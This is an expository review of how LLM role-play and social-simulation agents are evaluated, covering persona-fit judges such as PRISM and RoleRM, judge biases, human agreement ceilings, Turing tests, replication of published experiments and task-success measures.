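Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, test judges on the task they normally perform, which is deciding whether a reply fits a persona. They find that judges often give high marks to fluent, helpful replies that are out of character. Their alternative, PRISM, replaces one overall mark with three narrower questions:

- Task framing: what does the reply treat as the purpose of the exchange?
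- Interpersonal stance: how does the speaker relate to the other person?
- Linguistic style: how does the speaker put things?

For each question d, the judge chooses among three labels written for the persona. Label A fits the persona, B is unclear or mixed, and C is the opposite or doesn't fit. For Edda's stance, A might be "blunt and reserved" and C "warm and eager to please". PRISM doesn't ask the judge to write down an answer. It reads the model's internal score s for each label and converts the scores into probabilities:

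q_d(A) = exp(s_A) / [exp(s_A) + exp(s_B) + exp(s_C)]

The final score is the average probability of label A:

PRISM score = [q_task(A) + q_stance(A) + q_style(A)] / 3

If Edda's warm reply about beaches received 0.50, 0.05 and 0.20, its score would be 0.25. Her curt reply might receive 0.70, 0.90 and 0.86, for a score of 0.82. The curt reply's false claim about swimming would not lower its score, because none of PRISM's questions concerns facts. An evaluator needs to check facts separately.

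To test judges, Li and colleagues built hard negatives, which are replies that suit the conversation but not the persona. The easy set keeps a reply and reverses the persona, so a reply written for a very open-minded person is attributed to a closed-minded one. The hard set pairs the persona with a reply written for a different trait. In one conversation, a friend congratulates a writer on finishing a book. The reply written for an agreeable person praises the friend's kindness, while the hard negative, written for an extravert, thanks the friend and proposes dinner and drinks.

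This second reply is not clearly wrong. Agreeable people also take their friends to dinner, and a person can be both agreeable and extraverted. The benchmark counts it as a failure because its writer had another trait in mind. A third set, adapted from the SocialBench benchmark, gives one right reply and three wrong ones for characters such as Pinocchio.

### How ties distort the results

The table shows results on the hard set, where each group has one right reply and two wrong ones. In the pairwise score, the judge gets one point for preferring the right reply to a wrong one and half a point for a tie. Strict group accuracy gives credit only when the right reply scores higher than both wrong ones, so a tie for first gets no credit.

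| Judge | Method | Pairwise score | Strict group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Mark from 1 to 5 | 71.7 | 36.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | PRISM | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | Mark from 1 to 5 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | PRISM | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral | Mark from 1 to 5 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| Mistral | PRISM | 71.7 | 54.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mark from 1 to 5, after considering the three aspects | 79.1 | 46.6 |

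Ties may help explain Llama's very low 3.9%, since it gave whole numbers from 1 to 5. A judge that gave each reply a random decimal number would put the right one first in a third of the groups. With random whole numbers from 1 to 5, it would put the right reply alone in first place 24% of the time. That would fall to 12.5% if it used only 4 and 5, equally often, and to zero if it gave every reply a 4. Llama's marks did contain some information, since its pairwise score of 58.3 is above the 50 expected from guessing.

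PRISM's probabilities almost never tie, which gives it a large advantage in strict accuracy. With Llama, it gains 56 points in strict accuracy but only 18 in the pairwise score. The gains are 32 and 9 with Qwen2.5, and 35 and 14 with Mistral. The pairwise gains are still substantial, and they better estimate how much PRISM improves the judgement itself.

The comparison with GPT-5.4 changes in the same way. Li and colleagues note that PRISM with the small Qwen model beats GPT-5.4 by 68.2 to 46.6 in strict accuracy. Its lead in the pairwise score is less than 2 points. When they compared right and wrong replies across all conversations instead of within one group, GPT-5.4 was ahead, 78.6 to 76.0.

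It is also unclear how much the three questions contribute. With Llama on the hard set, the style question alone did as well as all three. With Mistral on the SocialBench set, the style question alone had a strict accuracy of about 80%, compared with 70.4% for the full method. Much of PRISM's benefit may therefore come from using the model's probabilities instead of whole-number marks. An evaluator can also use probabilities to get finer scores from an ordinary rubric, by multiplying each mark from 1 to 5 by the probability the model assigns to it and adding the results. Comparing PRISM with these scores would be fairer than comparing it with whole marks. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which are available from open-weight models but not from many commercial services.

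### Reward models and general judges on role-play

PRISM's test sets label a reply as right based on how someone constructed it, while *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* uses human preferences. Each question has two replies to the same conversation, and three annotators with advanced training in language technology chose the better one by majority vote. A judge is right if it prefers the same reply, so guessing would score 50%. The questions cover seven abilities, including storytelling, safety and role consistency.

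| Judge | All seven abilities | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM, trained for this task | 88.3% | 80.3% |
| InternLM2 20B reward model | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| CharacterRM | 61.1% | 56.3% |

The role-consistency result for CharacterRM, CharacterEval's reward model, is hard to distinguish from guessing. The percentages imply that this part of the test has only 71 questions, so a score of 56% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The general models' scores are also too close to rank.

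RoleRM's developers report a lead of more than 24% over the best open model, which fits only as a relative gain; the difference is about 18 percentage points. That is still too large to be chance, but the comparison favours RoleRM. Some of its training data came from the same four benchmarks as the test, though with different questions, and its annotators ranked replies by the same seven abilities. RoleRM was therefore trained on this project's standard of good role-play, while GPT-5 was not. Another team's annotators might prefer other replies, so that team should test RoleRM against their ratings before adopting it.

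### What else changes a judge's scores

The wording of the task can help one judge and hurt another. When Li and colleagues asked judges to consider the three aspects before giving an ordinary mark, strict accuracy on the hard set rose from 3.9% to 18.1% for Llama and fell from 36.5% to 28.4% for Qwen2.5. Changing the scale from five to seven points or raising the temperature also shifted the results noticeably. The choice of model also matters. The three small judges' pairwise scores on the hard set differed by up to 14 points with ordinary marks and up to 9 points with PRISM.

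A judge may also prefer replies from its own model family. Zhou and colleagues list this among known faults, but one of the two studies they cite is about how people respond to the framing of choices. The CoSER results are more relevant, because GPT-4o ranked its own acting first and human raters did not. In *ES-MemEval*, GPT-4o gave its own conversations a perfect 5.00 on all three qualities whenever the chatbot had access to the user's history. Without the history, however, it scored GPT-4o lower on memory than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 1.84 versus 2.95.

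Perfect marks for a judge's own family don't prove bias, because its replies might deserve them. To find out, an evaluator can compare the judge's errors on both families, with human scores as the standard:

own-family bias = (judge − people, on its own family's replies) − (judge − people, on the other family's replies)

Suppose people give an agent from the judge's own model family an average score of 3.8 and an agent from another family 4.0, while the judge gives them 4.3 and 4.0. The judge overrates the first agent by 0.5 and the second by 0, so its bias is half a point, which reverses the ranking. A judge from a third family should then score the same replies. If it overrates the same agent by the same amount, the cause is probably something both judges share, such as a tendency to score long replies higher.

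Training an agent on a judge's scores creates a similar problem. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1 scored replies while the memory model was being trained and then scored the finished system, which could inflate the final scores. The researchers report that checks with other judges and with people found no such bias. A measure that was not part of the reward also supports their conclusion, since the trained memory retrieved 73% of the interpretations the character needed, compared with 41% for the best rival. Still, a judge used in training shouldn't be the only judge in the final test.

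### How well people agree

A judge can't match everyone if people disagree with one another. Before deciding whether a kappa of 0.5 is good enough, an evaluator needs to know the kappa a person would achieve on the same replies, which is called the human ceiling.

With three human raters, the simplest method is to average the kappa for each pair of raters, then average the kappa between the judge and each rater. If the raters average 0.55 with one another and the judge averages 0.50 with them, replacing one of the raters with the judge would change little. But if the raters average 0.85 with one another, a judge that averages 0.50 with them is failing to detect something the raters can.

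The judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another must be measured against the same standard. An average of several people's scores contains less random error than one person's scores, so other scores tend to correlate more strongly with it. Suppose single raters have a correlation of 0.50 with one another. The average of three raters then has a reliability of (3 × 0.50) / (1 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.75, and a fourth person's correlation with that average would be about √(0.50 × 0.75), or 0.61. A judge whose correlation with the average is also 0.61 is therefore about as good as one person. Comparing its 0.61 with the 0.50 between single raters would make it appear better than people.

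Li and colleagues report human results for 50 groups from each of their sets. On the easy set, people had a pairwise score of 99.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 98.5, so the judge had almost no room to improve. On the hard set, people scored 90.5 and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1. Krippendorff's alpha among the three raters was 0.57 on the hard set, which is consistent with the doubt about whether all the replies labelled wrong in that set are really wrong.

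Human strict accuracy on the hard set, reported as 75.0%, is harder to use. With 50 groups, a strict count can only produce even percentages, and counting each rater separately would not produce 75.0% either. Ties may have received half credit, in which case the figure isn't comparable with the judges' strict scores.

Some disagreement between annotators is systematic. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. Similarly, readers who know a novel may reject a performance that newcomers enjoy, and clinicians may notice faults in a simulated patient that students miss. Averaging the ratings of two such groups produces a standard that represents neither. The evaluator should calculate a ceiling for each group and decide whose judgement the score is meant to predict.

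### A validation procedure

Chehbouni and colleagues offer 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, covering its purpose, criteria, design and testing. They stress that correlation with a reference is only one aspect of validity, because an evaluator also has to ask what the criteria miss and what would follow from a wrong score. Their examples come from summarisation, content safety and data labelling, but the approach carries over to role-play:

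1. Write down the decision the score will support and the mistake that would do most harm. For a simulated patient, that might be accepting one who tells students everything at once.
2. Collect replies from every agent in the comparison and from many characters. Add hard negatives until about half the replies are flawed, including some that are charming but out of character and some in the right voice but with the facts wrong.
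3. Have at least three suitable people score the replies independently, without knowing which agent wrote them. Let them answer "no evidence". Keep their separate scores and calculate the human ceiling.
4. Divide the replies into two sets with different characters. Use the first set to choose the judge, the prompt and the scale, and record everything that was tried.
5. Run the final version once on the second set. Report the full table of matches and mismatches, a weighted kappa and a correlation, each with an interval from resampling characters.
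6. Report separately how many flawed replies the judge caught and how many good ones it rejected. With 50 flawed replies and 80% caught, the margin is about 11 points either way, and it is wider if the replies come from only a few characters.
7. Repeat the test with the replies in a different order, another scale and a judge from another model family. Lengthen some replies without changing their content to see whether their scores rise.
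8. Check whether the judge ranks the agents as people do. A judge can do well on single replies and still favour one agent consistently.
9. Compare the results with the ceiling for each quality. Use the judge where it comes close, and have people score the rest.
10. Repeat a smaller version of the test whenever the judge model, the agents or the kind of character changes.

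## Testing whether behaviour is human-like

Even a trustworthy judge can only show that an agent fits its persona. To learn whether real people behave that way, an evaluator has to compare the agent with human judgement or behaviour. The easiest comparison is with an observer's idea of how people behave. More demanding tests use one person's actual answers, the range of answers in a population, or the effect that an experiment had on its participants.

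### An observer's impression

Simulations of social life are often judged by whether they seem believable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. In 22 of them the main validation was subjective, and 15 offered no other kind. Subjective validation here covers not only believability but also loose comparisons with familiar social patterns such as conformity. Judgements by people or language models were a main technique in 12 studies, and so were comparisons with data from real people. One researcher did all the coding, so another might get slightly different counts.

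In *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) simulated 1,000 residents of Tokyo with agents that plan their days, choose places to visit and talk to one another. GPT-4o rated 20,000 outputs from each of six systems for human-likeness, from 1 to 5. CitySim scored highest in every category, with 4.37 for daily activities, 4.23 for dialogue, 4.14 for travel and 4.09 for reactions to events. The design used in Smallville scored 3.11 for activities and 3.96 for dialogue.

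The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, which is from the same model family as the judge, and Bougie and Watanabe concede that this may inflate the scores. If the rival systems ran on the same model, as the study's settings suggest, the bias probably affects the level of the scores more than the ranking. A bigger problem is that the study gives no rating for real people's days, so readers can't tell whether 4.37 is close to what a human diary would get.

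Bougie and Watanabe also compared CitySim with human data, with mixed results. The time agents spent on work, sleep and other activities closely matched a national survey. But when agents with the profiles of real survey respondents answered questions about well-being after three simulated weeks, their answers often put them at the wrong one of five levels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CitySim scored 0.36 and the best rival system 0.28. A conventional statistical model scored 0.45, although it had the advantage of training on the survey data.

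A Turing test also collects impressions, but it includes real people for comparison. In the two-party version, a judge talks to either a person or a machine and decides which it was. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that after five minutes, judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and real people 67%. In the three-party version, the judge talks to both and picks the human, so judges would pick a perfect imitation half the time.

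Jones and Bergen first reported their three-party test in 2025. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a particular human character and style, won 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 won 56%. Particle.news' *Study Finds GPT‑4.5 Can Be Mistaken for a Human* reports that GPT-4.5 won only about 36% of the time without the persona prompt, so whether the model passed depended on its instructions.

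GPT-4.5's score of 73% is further from perfect imitation than a score of 56%. If it had behaved exactly as people do, judges could only have guessed, and it would have scored about 50%. They evidently noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and the real person, and took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. A model can also pass the test by seeming human without fitting its persona.

### Why fluent text misleads observers

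An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), looked at what judges based their decisions on. Linguistic style accounted for 35% and social or emotional traits for 27%. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's statements into questions, passed as human in 22% of games, about as often as GPT-3.5 (20%). Judges who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at spotting the machine, so a believability score also depends on who is judging. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen now says the Turing test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead of intelligence.

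Taillandier and colleagues list a "fluency fallacy" among the risks for people who evaluate simulations. They argue that human-sounding dialogue does not establish that an agent is a sound model of how people decide. Language models learn from text, so they are strongest at wording, and wording is most of what an observer can see in a transcript. An observer might therefore give full marks to the miser from the earlier example, who talks about thrift but gives his money away.

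*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* warns that more training may not fix this. Fine-tuning on stories can improve how an agent describes its motives without making it act on them when incentives change. The paper also notes that selected transcripts can hide how much results vary between runs.

Evaluators can reduce the advantage of good prose. Before one comparison, Bougie and Watanabe had another model rewrite every system's daily routines in a uniform format, so that the judge would compare the routines and not the writing. Mixing in unlabelled routines from real people would provide the missing human score. Observers would still judge by their own idea of normal behaviour, which the 73% result suggests can be wrong.

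### One person's own answers

If an agent represents a real individual, the evaluator can ask both of them the same questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues did this with agents built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 people. Hullman and colleagues describe the measure, which allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

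normalised accuracy = share of a person's answers the agent gives / share the person gives again two weeks later

If a woman repeats 80% of her answers when asked again and her agent matches 68% of her answers, the normalised accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80, or 0.85. The study reports the same figure for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. It means that the agents matched people's answers 85% as often as people repeated their own, not that 85% of the agents' answers were right. Toubia and colleagues used a similar measure for experiments in behavioural economics and found 88%.

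Dividing by consistency is fair, because no agent should lose marks for failing to predict a change of mind, but it means that normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Suppose a man is undecided on a question and has a 70% chance of saying yes each time he is asked. His two answers will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. An agent that always says yes will match him 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.70 / 0.58, or 1.21. Inconsistent people can therefore raise the average, so an evaluator should report accuracy and consistency separately as well as their ratio. It also helps to report the ratio for a simple baseline, such as the most common answer among people of the same age and sex, because the baseline will also do well on questions where nearly everyone agrees.

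Predicting what someone will write is harder than predicting a survey answer. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) gave small models a post or news article and asked them to predict a particular user's reply. They tested 650 users each in English, German and Luxembourgish. Depending on the condition, the model saw a biography that a larger model had inferred from the user's earlier replies, up to 29 of those replies, both, or neither.

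The table shows the English results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The length ratio compares the model's reply with the real one, so 1 is ideal. The distance measures, on a scale from 0 to 2, how far apart the two replies are in meaning.

| What the model saw besides the post | Length ratio before fine-tuning | Distance before fine-tuning | Distance after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
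| Nothing | 4.42 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 1.12 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, a model given only a biography wrote replies almost five times too long. Giving it real replies brought the length and meaning of its output much closer to those of real ones. Schwager and colleagues recommend using real behaviour instead of descriptions when it is available. After fine-tuning on other users' replies, the choice between a biography and real replies made little difference, which they interpret as the model learning to infer the persona from the replies.

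A fine-tuned model given no information about the user (top row) did as well (0.418) as an ordinary model given the biography and the replies (0.420). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how people on the platform write in general. Knowing the individual reduced the distance by only a further 0.021. Giving the model a stranger's earlier replies would show how much of the replies' benefit depends on their being the user's own.

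In the Luxembourgish study, fine-tuning improved the form of Ministral's replies but not their content. The replies went from about three times too long to nearly the right length, and their word overlap with the real ones increased. Yet their distance in meaning from the real ones rose slightly, from 0.583 to 0.597. A test of style alone would have made the fine-tuning look like a clear success. The study used only automatic measures, and its models had about 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. It also had no equivalent of the two-week retest, so nobody knows how closely users would match their own comments if they wrote them again.

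### The spread of answers in a population

Accurate predictions for individuals can still produce a misleading population. Among 100 people like the undecided man, about 70 say yes on any given day and 30 say no. If each person's agent gives the likelier answer, which is the best guess for that person, all 100 agents will say yes.

The same thing can happen with answers on a scale, where it is easy to miss because the average comes out right. Suppose a polling firm asks 100 people, half of them young and half old, how much they trust their local hospital, from 1 to 5. Twenty people choose each answer, and the spread of answers is the same among the young as among the old. The firm then tries two sets of agents. In the flattened set, 80 agents answer 3, ten answer 2 and ten answer 4. In the caricatured set, the young agents answer 1, 2 or 3 and the old agents answer 3, 4 or 5, with 20 agents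 again choosing each answer.

| | Real people | Flattened agents | Caricatured agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.41 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| Share answering 1 or 5 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Average among the young | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Average among the old | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Neither fault shows up in the average. The standard deviation reveals the flattening, but the caricatured agents match the real overall distribution exactly, even though they show a conflict between generations that the real people don't have. So an evaluator has to compare the distribution within each group as well as overall. The earth mover's distance, described earlier for sentence scores, also works here, and is 1 point for the flattened agents.

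Too little spread in agents' answers also exaggerates the results of experiments. Suppose a leaflet raises trust by 0.2 points, and the firm compares 100 readers with 100 non-readers. Among real people, the increase is 0.14 standard deviations and equals one standard error, so it could easily be chance. Among the agents, whose answers vary less, the same increase is 0.45 standard deviations and more than three standard errors. The firm would report a clear effect that a survey of the same number of real people could not establish.

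Several reviews report both faults. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists a lack of behavioural diversity among the main concerns about language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg cite studies in which models produced exaggerated stereotypes when impersonating members of a group. They also describe a simulation of Reddit in which early likes and dislikes swayed agents more than they sway real users, which suggests that interaction between agents can further reduce the variety in their behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues warn that agents may converge on an "average persona" even when their initial profiles vary, and that researchers need to test for this directly.

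These reviews mostly summarise other people's experiments, many of which used older models. They are good evidence that the problem recurs, but they don't show how large it is for a current model or a particular group. A polling firm would need to measure that itself, using real answers from each group it intends to simulate.

### Effects from published experiments

Another way to test a simulated population is to run an experiment on it whose result in people is known. In a classic study of framing, people tended to choose a safe option when a problem described gains and a gamble when it described the same outcomes as losses. If agents behave like people, changing the wording should change their choices in the same direction and by a similar amount.

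Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 such studies, published between 1946 and 2007, from about 100 candidates. They cover individual judgement, strategic games and social psychology. The procedure has four steps:

1. Filter. A language model checks whether a paper documents its materials and statistics and needs no special equipment, such as a brain scanner. People verify the checklist and decide whether to include the study.
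2. Extract. The model turns the paper into a structured record of the conditions, tasks, statistical tests and human results, which people correct.
3. Execute. Agents take part one at a time, in the original conditions and usually in the original numbers. They answer as participants, and nobody asks them what the study found.
4. Evaluate. Ordinary statistical software repeats the original analysis on the agents' answers.

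Liu and colleagues' follow-up paper, *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, uses the same 12 studies but scores only hypotheses that later human studies support, either by testing nearly the same comparison or by confirming the broader effect. This leaves 45 hypotheses, with 6,588 simulated participants for each combination of model and agent design.

Both papers score agreement in two ways. The probability alignment score (PAS) measures whether people and agents support the same conclusion. For each group, the evaluator calculates a Bayes factor Λ, which is how much better the data fit an effect than no effect, and converts it into a probability:

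π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

The score is the probability that the two conclusions agree:

PAS = π(people) × π(agents) + [1 − π(people)] × [1 − π(agents)]

In one example from *HumanStudy-Bench*, the human data make an effect almost certain (π ≈ 1), while the agents' data give it a probability of 0.13. The formula yields 0.13, although the paper prints 0.20. For hypotheses with a direction, the score treats positive effects, negative effects and no effect as separate outcomes, so agents that reverse a human finding receive a value close to zero.

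The effect consistency score (ECS) measures whether agents' effects match human effects in size. It multiplies the correlation between the two sets of effects by a penalty for differences in their average and spread. For example, if three human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the agents' effects are 2, 5 and 8, the correlation is 1, but the ECS is only 0.05 because the agents' effects are ten times too large.

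Ten models took part with four agent designs. The table gives the average PAS across the models, calculated from the results in each paper.

| What the agent is told | *HumanStudy-Bench* | Successor paper |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| To act as a participant in a study | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Also its age, gender, occupation and so on | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Also a life story | 0.42 | 0.47 |

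In both papers, telling a model to act as a participant did not help on average, demographic details helped a little, and a life story added almost nothing more. Individual results varied widely around these averages. In the successor paper, adding the life story improved agreement on 15 of the 45 hypotheses and worsened it on 11. A design that reproduces one experiment may therefore not reproduce another.

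Scores for single tests were often extreme, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect. In the framing task, for instance, agents often preferred the safe option under both wordings. In another study, students rated their peers as 1.71 points more comfortable with campus drinking than themselves, but the typical gap among agents was 0.63.

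Agents did worse on the size of effects. Among simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice as large as the human ones, with overestimates more common. The best ECS was 0.27 in *HumanStudy-Bench* and 0.29 in the successor paper. A perfect repetition of the studies with new people would score about 0.93, because effect sizes vary by chance from one sample to the next. An agent could therefore be right that two leaflets both work and still be a poor guide to which works better.

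The table also shows that the averages differ between the two papers by 0.05 to 0.08, which is more than any change of design produced. GPT-5 Nano, given only the task, rose from 0.36 to 0.52. Likely reasons are the choice of hypotheses and the method of averaging. *HumanStudy-Bench* averaged tests on a logarithmic scale, which gives a single very low score a lot of weight. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0001 average 0.17 on that scale and 0.60 with the ordinary mean that the successor paper uses. The two papers also report different results for drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model, which might be expected to restore some human variety. The mixture did significantly worse than the typical single model in *HumanStudy-Bench* but at least as well as most single models in the successor paper. Raising the temperature, another way to get more varied answers, had no consistent effect on agreement.

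Famous experiments appear in models' training data, so agents might reproduce a result from memory. Liu and colleagues argue that this did not inflate the scores much. The models usually identified the studies but still failed to reproduce them, and disguising or rewording the tasks changed the PAS by at most 5.2 points out of 100. This evidence is convincing for these results, but an agent that scored much higher would need the same check.

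The benchmark concentrates on effects that are known to exist, so it is poorly suited to catching agents that also produce effects where people show none. Hullman and colleagues describe a larger comparison, by Cui and colleagues, that checked for this across 156 studies. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. One cause could be too little spread in the models' responses, as in the leaflet example. A fair test should therefore include experiments that found no significant effect in people.

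The results also provide little evidence about the strongest current models, because most of the ten tested were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and newer models have replaced them. The original participants were mostly from Western, educated populations, so even a perfect score would be limited evidence about anyone else.

### What a match proves

Suppose a health service simulates 1,000 men like the bus driver and finds that 30% see a doctor within a week of feeling chest pain, the same share as in its records. The agents delay because the model was trained on text in which men dislike going to the doctor, while the men in the records delay because the surgery closes before their shifts end. If the service extends its opening hours, the men will come sooner, but the agents' behaviour may not change.

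The main objection to treating a match as an explanation is that several mechanisms at the level of individuals can produce the same pattern in a society. Larooij and Törnberg's *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of the review, illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s, which seemed to show that segregation arises from people's mutual dislike. The model could produce the pattern without institutional causes such as redlining, the refusal of lenders to serve certain neighbourhoods, but that did not show that those causes were unimportant in real cities.

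*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) separates a model's ability to reproduce a phenomenon from the plausibility of how it does so. The paper borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver, in which two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers correctly, but not in the way most people do. To support an explanation, researchers have to state which parts of the simulation correspond to which causes in the world, and give evidence for the correspondence. This is harder with language models than with older simulations, because nobody wrote the rules that the agents follow. The models may also have already learned the pattern researchers hope to see emerge, since their training data includes social-science papers.

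Zhao and colleagues accept that some uses don't need an explanation. A barometer helps predict the weather without causing it. They argue that when researchers can check predictions against real outcomes, that check may be enough. The health service could use its agents to forecast next month's appointments, as long as the forecasts stay accurate and nothing important changes. It could not rely on the agents to choose between longer opening hours and an advertising campaign if it had tried neither.

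Taillandier and colleagues are stricter about prediction. They think precise forecasts from unconstrained language models are unsupported at present, because the results vary between runs and with the wording of the prompt. They see most value in games and training, where a plausible character is often enough. They accept exploratory work if the patterns hold across new runs, reworded prompts and a change of model. For causal explanations, they would confine the language model to limited tasks inside a simulation whose rules people can inspect. They warn that even then, a rigorous-looking environment can lend untested agents undeserved credibility.

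For estimates about a population, Hullman and colleagues describe statistical calibration, which uses a sample of real people to correct the simulated answers. It doesn't assume a correct mechanism or human-like agents. In a simple version, 200 men might rate their willingness to see a doctor at 3.4 on average, while agents with the same 200 profiles average 3.9, which is 0.5 too high. If another 10,000 agents average 3.8, the corrected estimate is 3.3. This works only if the 200 men are a fair sample of the population that the 10,000 agents represent. The benefit also depends on how consistent the agents' errors are. If the errors vary from man to man as much as the men's own answers do, the estimate is no more precise with the agents than with the survey alone.

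## Measuring task success

An agent can fit its persona and behave much as real people do, yet be useless for its purpose. The way to test for this depends on the purpose. In a murder mystery, an evaluator can use a fixed rule to check whether a player named the right culprit. If a character is trying to persuade a friend to join a trip, a judge has to read the conversation to assess how far the character got, because no fixed rule can measure that. The success of a training simulator only becomes clear later, when the trainee works with someone else.

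| What decides success | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A rule applied to the result | Did the player name the murderer? | The rule may leave out what matters |
| A judge's reading of the conversation | How close did Sam come to persuading Mia? | The judge may reward talk that only sounds like progress |
| People's later performance | Do counsellors show more empathy after practising? | Studies are slow, small and open to other explanations |

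### Outcomes that rules decide

The murder mystery games that Zhong and colleagues used end with a vote, and software can compare each vote with the script. Claude had the best role-playing score, 7.89 out of 10, but named the murderer in only 19.2% of cases. Mistral Small 3.1 scored 7.53 and named the murderer in 33.1%. Training a small Qwen model for the game raised its share of correct votes from 25.6% to 36.9%, while its role-playing score fell from 7.11 to 6.82. All these models are old, but anyone choosing among them by role-playing score would have picked one that was bad at identifying the murderer.

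In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 games of bargaining, bluffing, alliances and hidden roles against one another. The rules determined every result. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o led overall, but the weakest model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, came first in three games. Success also depended on the side a model played. In Resistance, saboteurs hide among the members of a team. GPT-5 mini was the best model at finding saboteurs but only average at being one, a difference that a single score for the game would have hidden.

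A scoring rule is objective only about the outcome it measures, which may not be the outcome a player wants. SocialGym's bargaining game counts the player with fewer tokens as the loser. GPT-5 mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half the tokens. These deals count as losses, but a player who wanted a deal might reasonably prefer 40 tokens to no agreement.

### The same request with and without a profession

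People often tell a model to answer as a doctor or an engineer because they expect better work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what the assigned role changes. They took real requests from two collections of chatbot conversations and prepared two versions of each request, one with the user's chosen role and one without. In one example, the task is to write a short guideline on acute heart failure, and the role is cardiologist.

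Both versions included the same one to three constraints that software can check, such as a word count, a required ending or a ban on commas. A simulated user then continued the conversation, usually to five turns. For qualities that software can't check, a model used the version without the role to write a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and an LLM judge applied that checklist to both versions. The share of questions passed became a score from 1 to 5.

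Of these qualities, expert depth and avoiding unsupported specifics matter most here. Expert depth means reasoning that goes beyond a generic answer, for instance by weighing trade-offs and unusual cases. A reply scores lower on avoiding unsupported specifics when it contains statistics, citations or names that nothing in the conversation supports. The judge did not look anything up, so even a true statistic could lower the score.

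| Model | All constraints met, without → with role | Expert depth, without → with role | Avoiding unsupported specifics, without → with role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.9% → 52.4% | 2.56 → 3.55 | 4.63 → 4.51 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 80.3% → 53.4% | 2.84 → 3.76 | 4.70 → 4.62 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 80.3% → 53.2% | 2.93 → 3.91 | 4.73 → 4.74 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | 3.24 → 4.20 | 4.78 → 4.75 |
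| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | 3.45 → 3.83 | 4.88 → 4.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.78 → 4.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.72 → 4.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | 1.99 → 2.04 | 4.80 → 4.76 |

The role lowered strict instruction-following in every model, by 17 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 30 in Llama 3.3. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a 13th month's salary in German text, and the added constraint banned commas from the whole response. The model returned only the pattern when it had no role, but as an "analyst" it also added an explanation with four commas and noted that the pattern itself had none.

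Since software counted these failures, a judge's preferences can't explain them. The eight models ranged from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4. They met all the constraints in 75% to 89% of cases without a role, but in only 52% to 60% with one. It would be surprising if a role brought such different models down to nearly the same level. Some of the prompts with roles may have had a fault that made the constraints hard for any model to meet. Checking whether all eight models failed on the same prompts would help to settle this.

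Expert depth rose by 0.92 to 0.99 points in the four Qwen models. Ji and colleagues divide these gains by 5 and report them as 18 to 20 percentage points. Depth hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3. The abstract describes gains in depth and in producing complete, usable documents "across eight models", but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained in neither, and its score for complete documents fell from 4.05 to 3.82.

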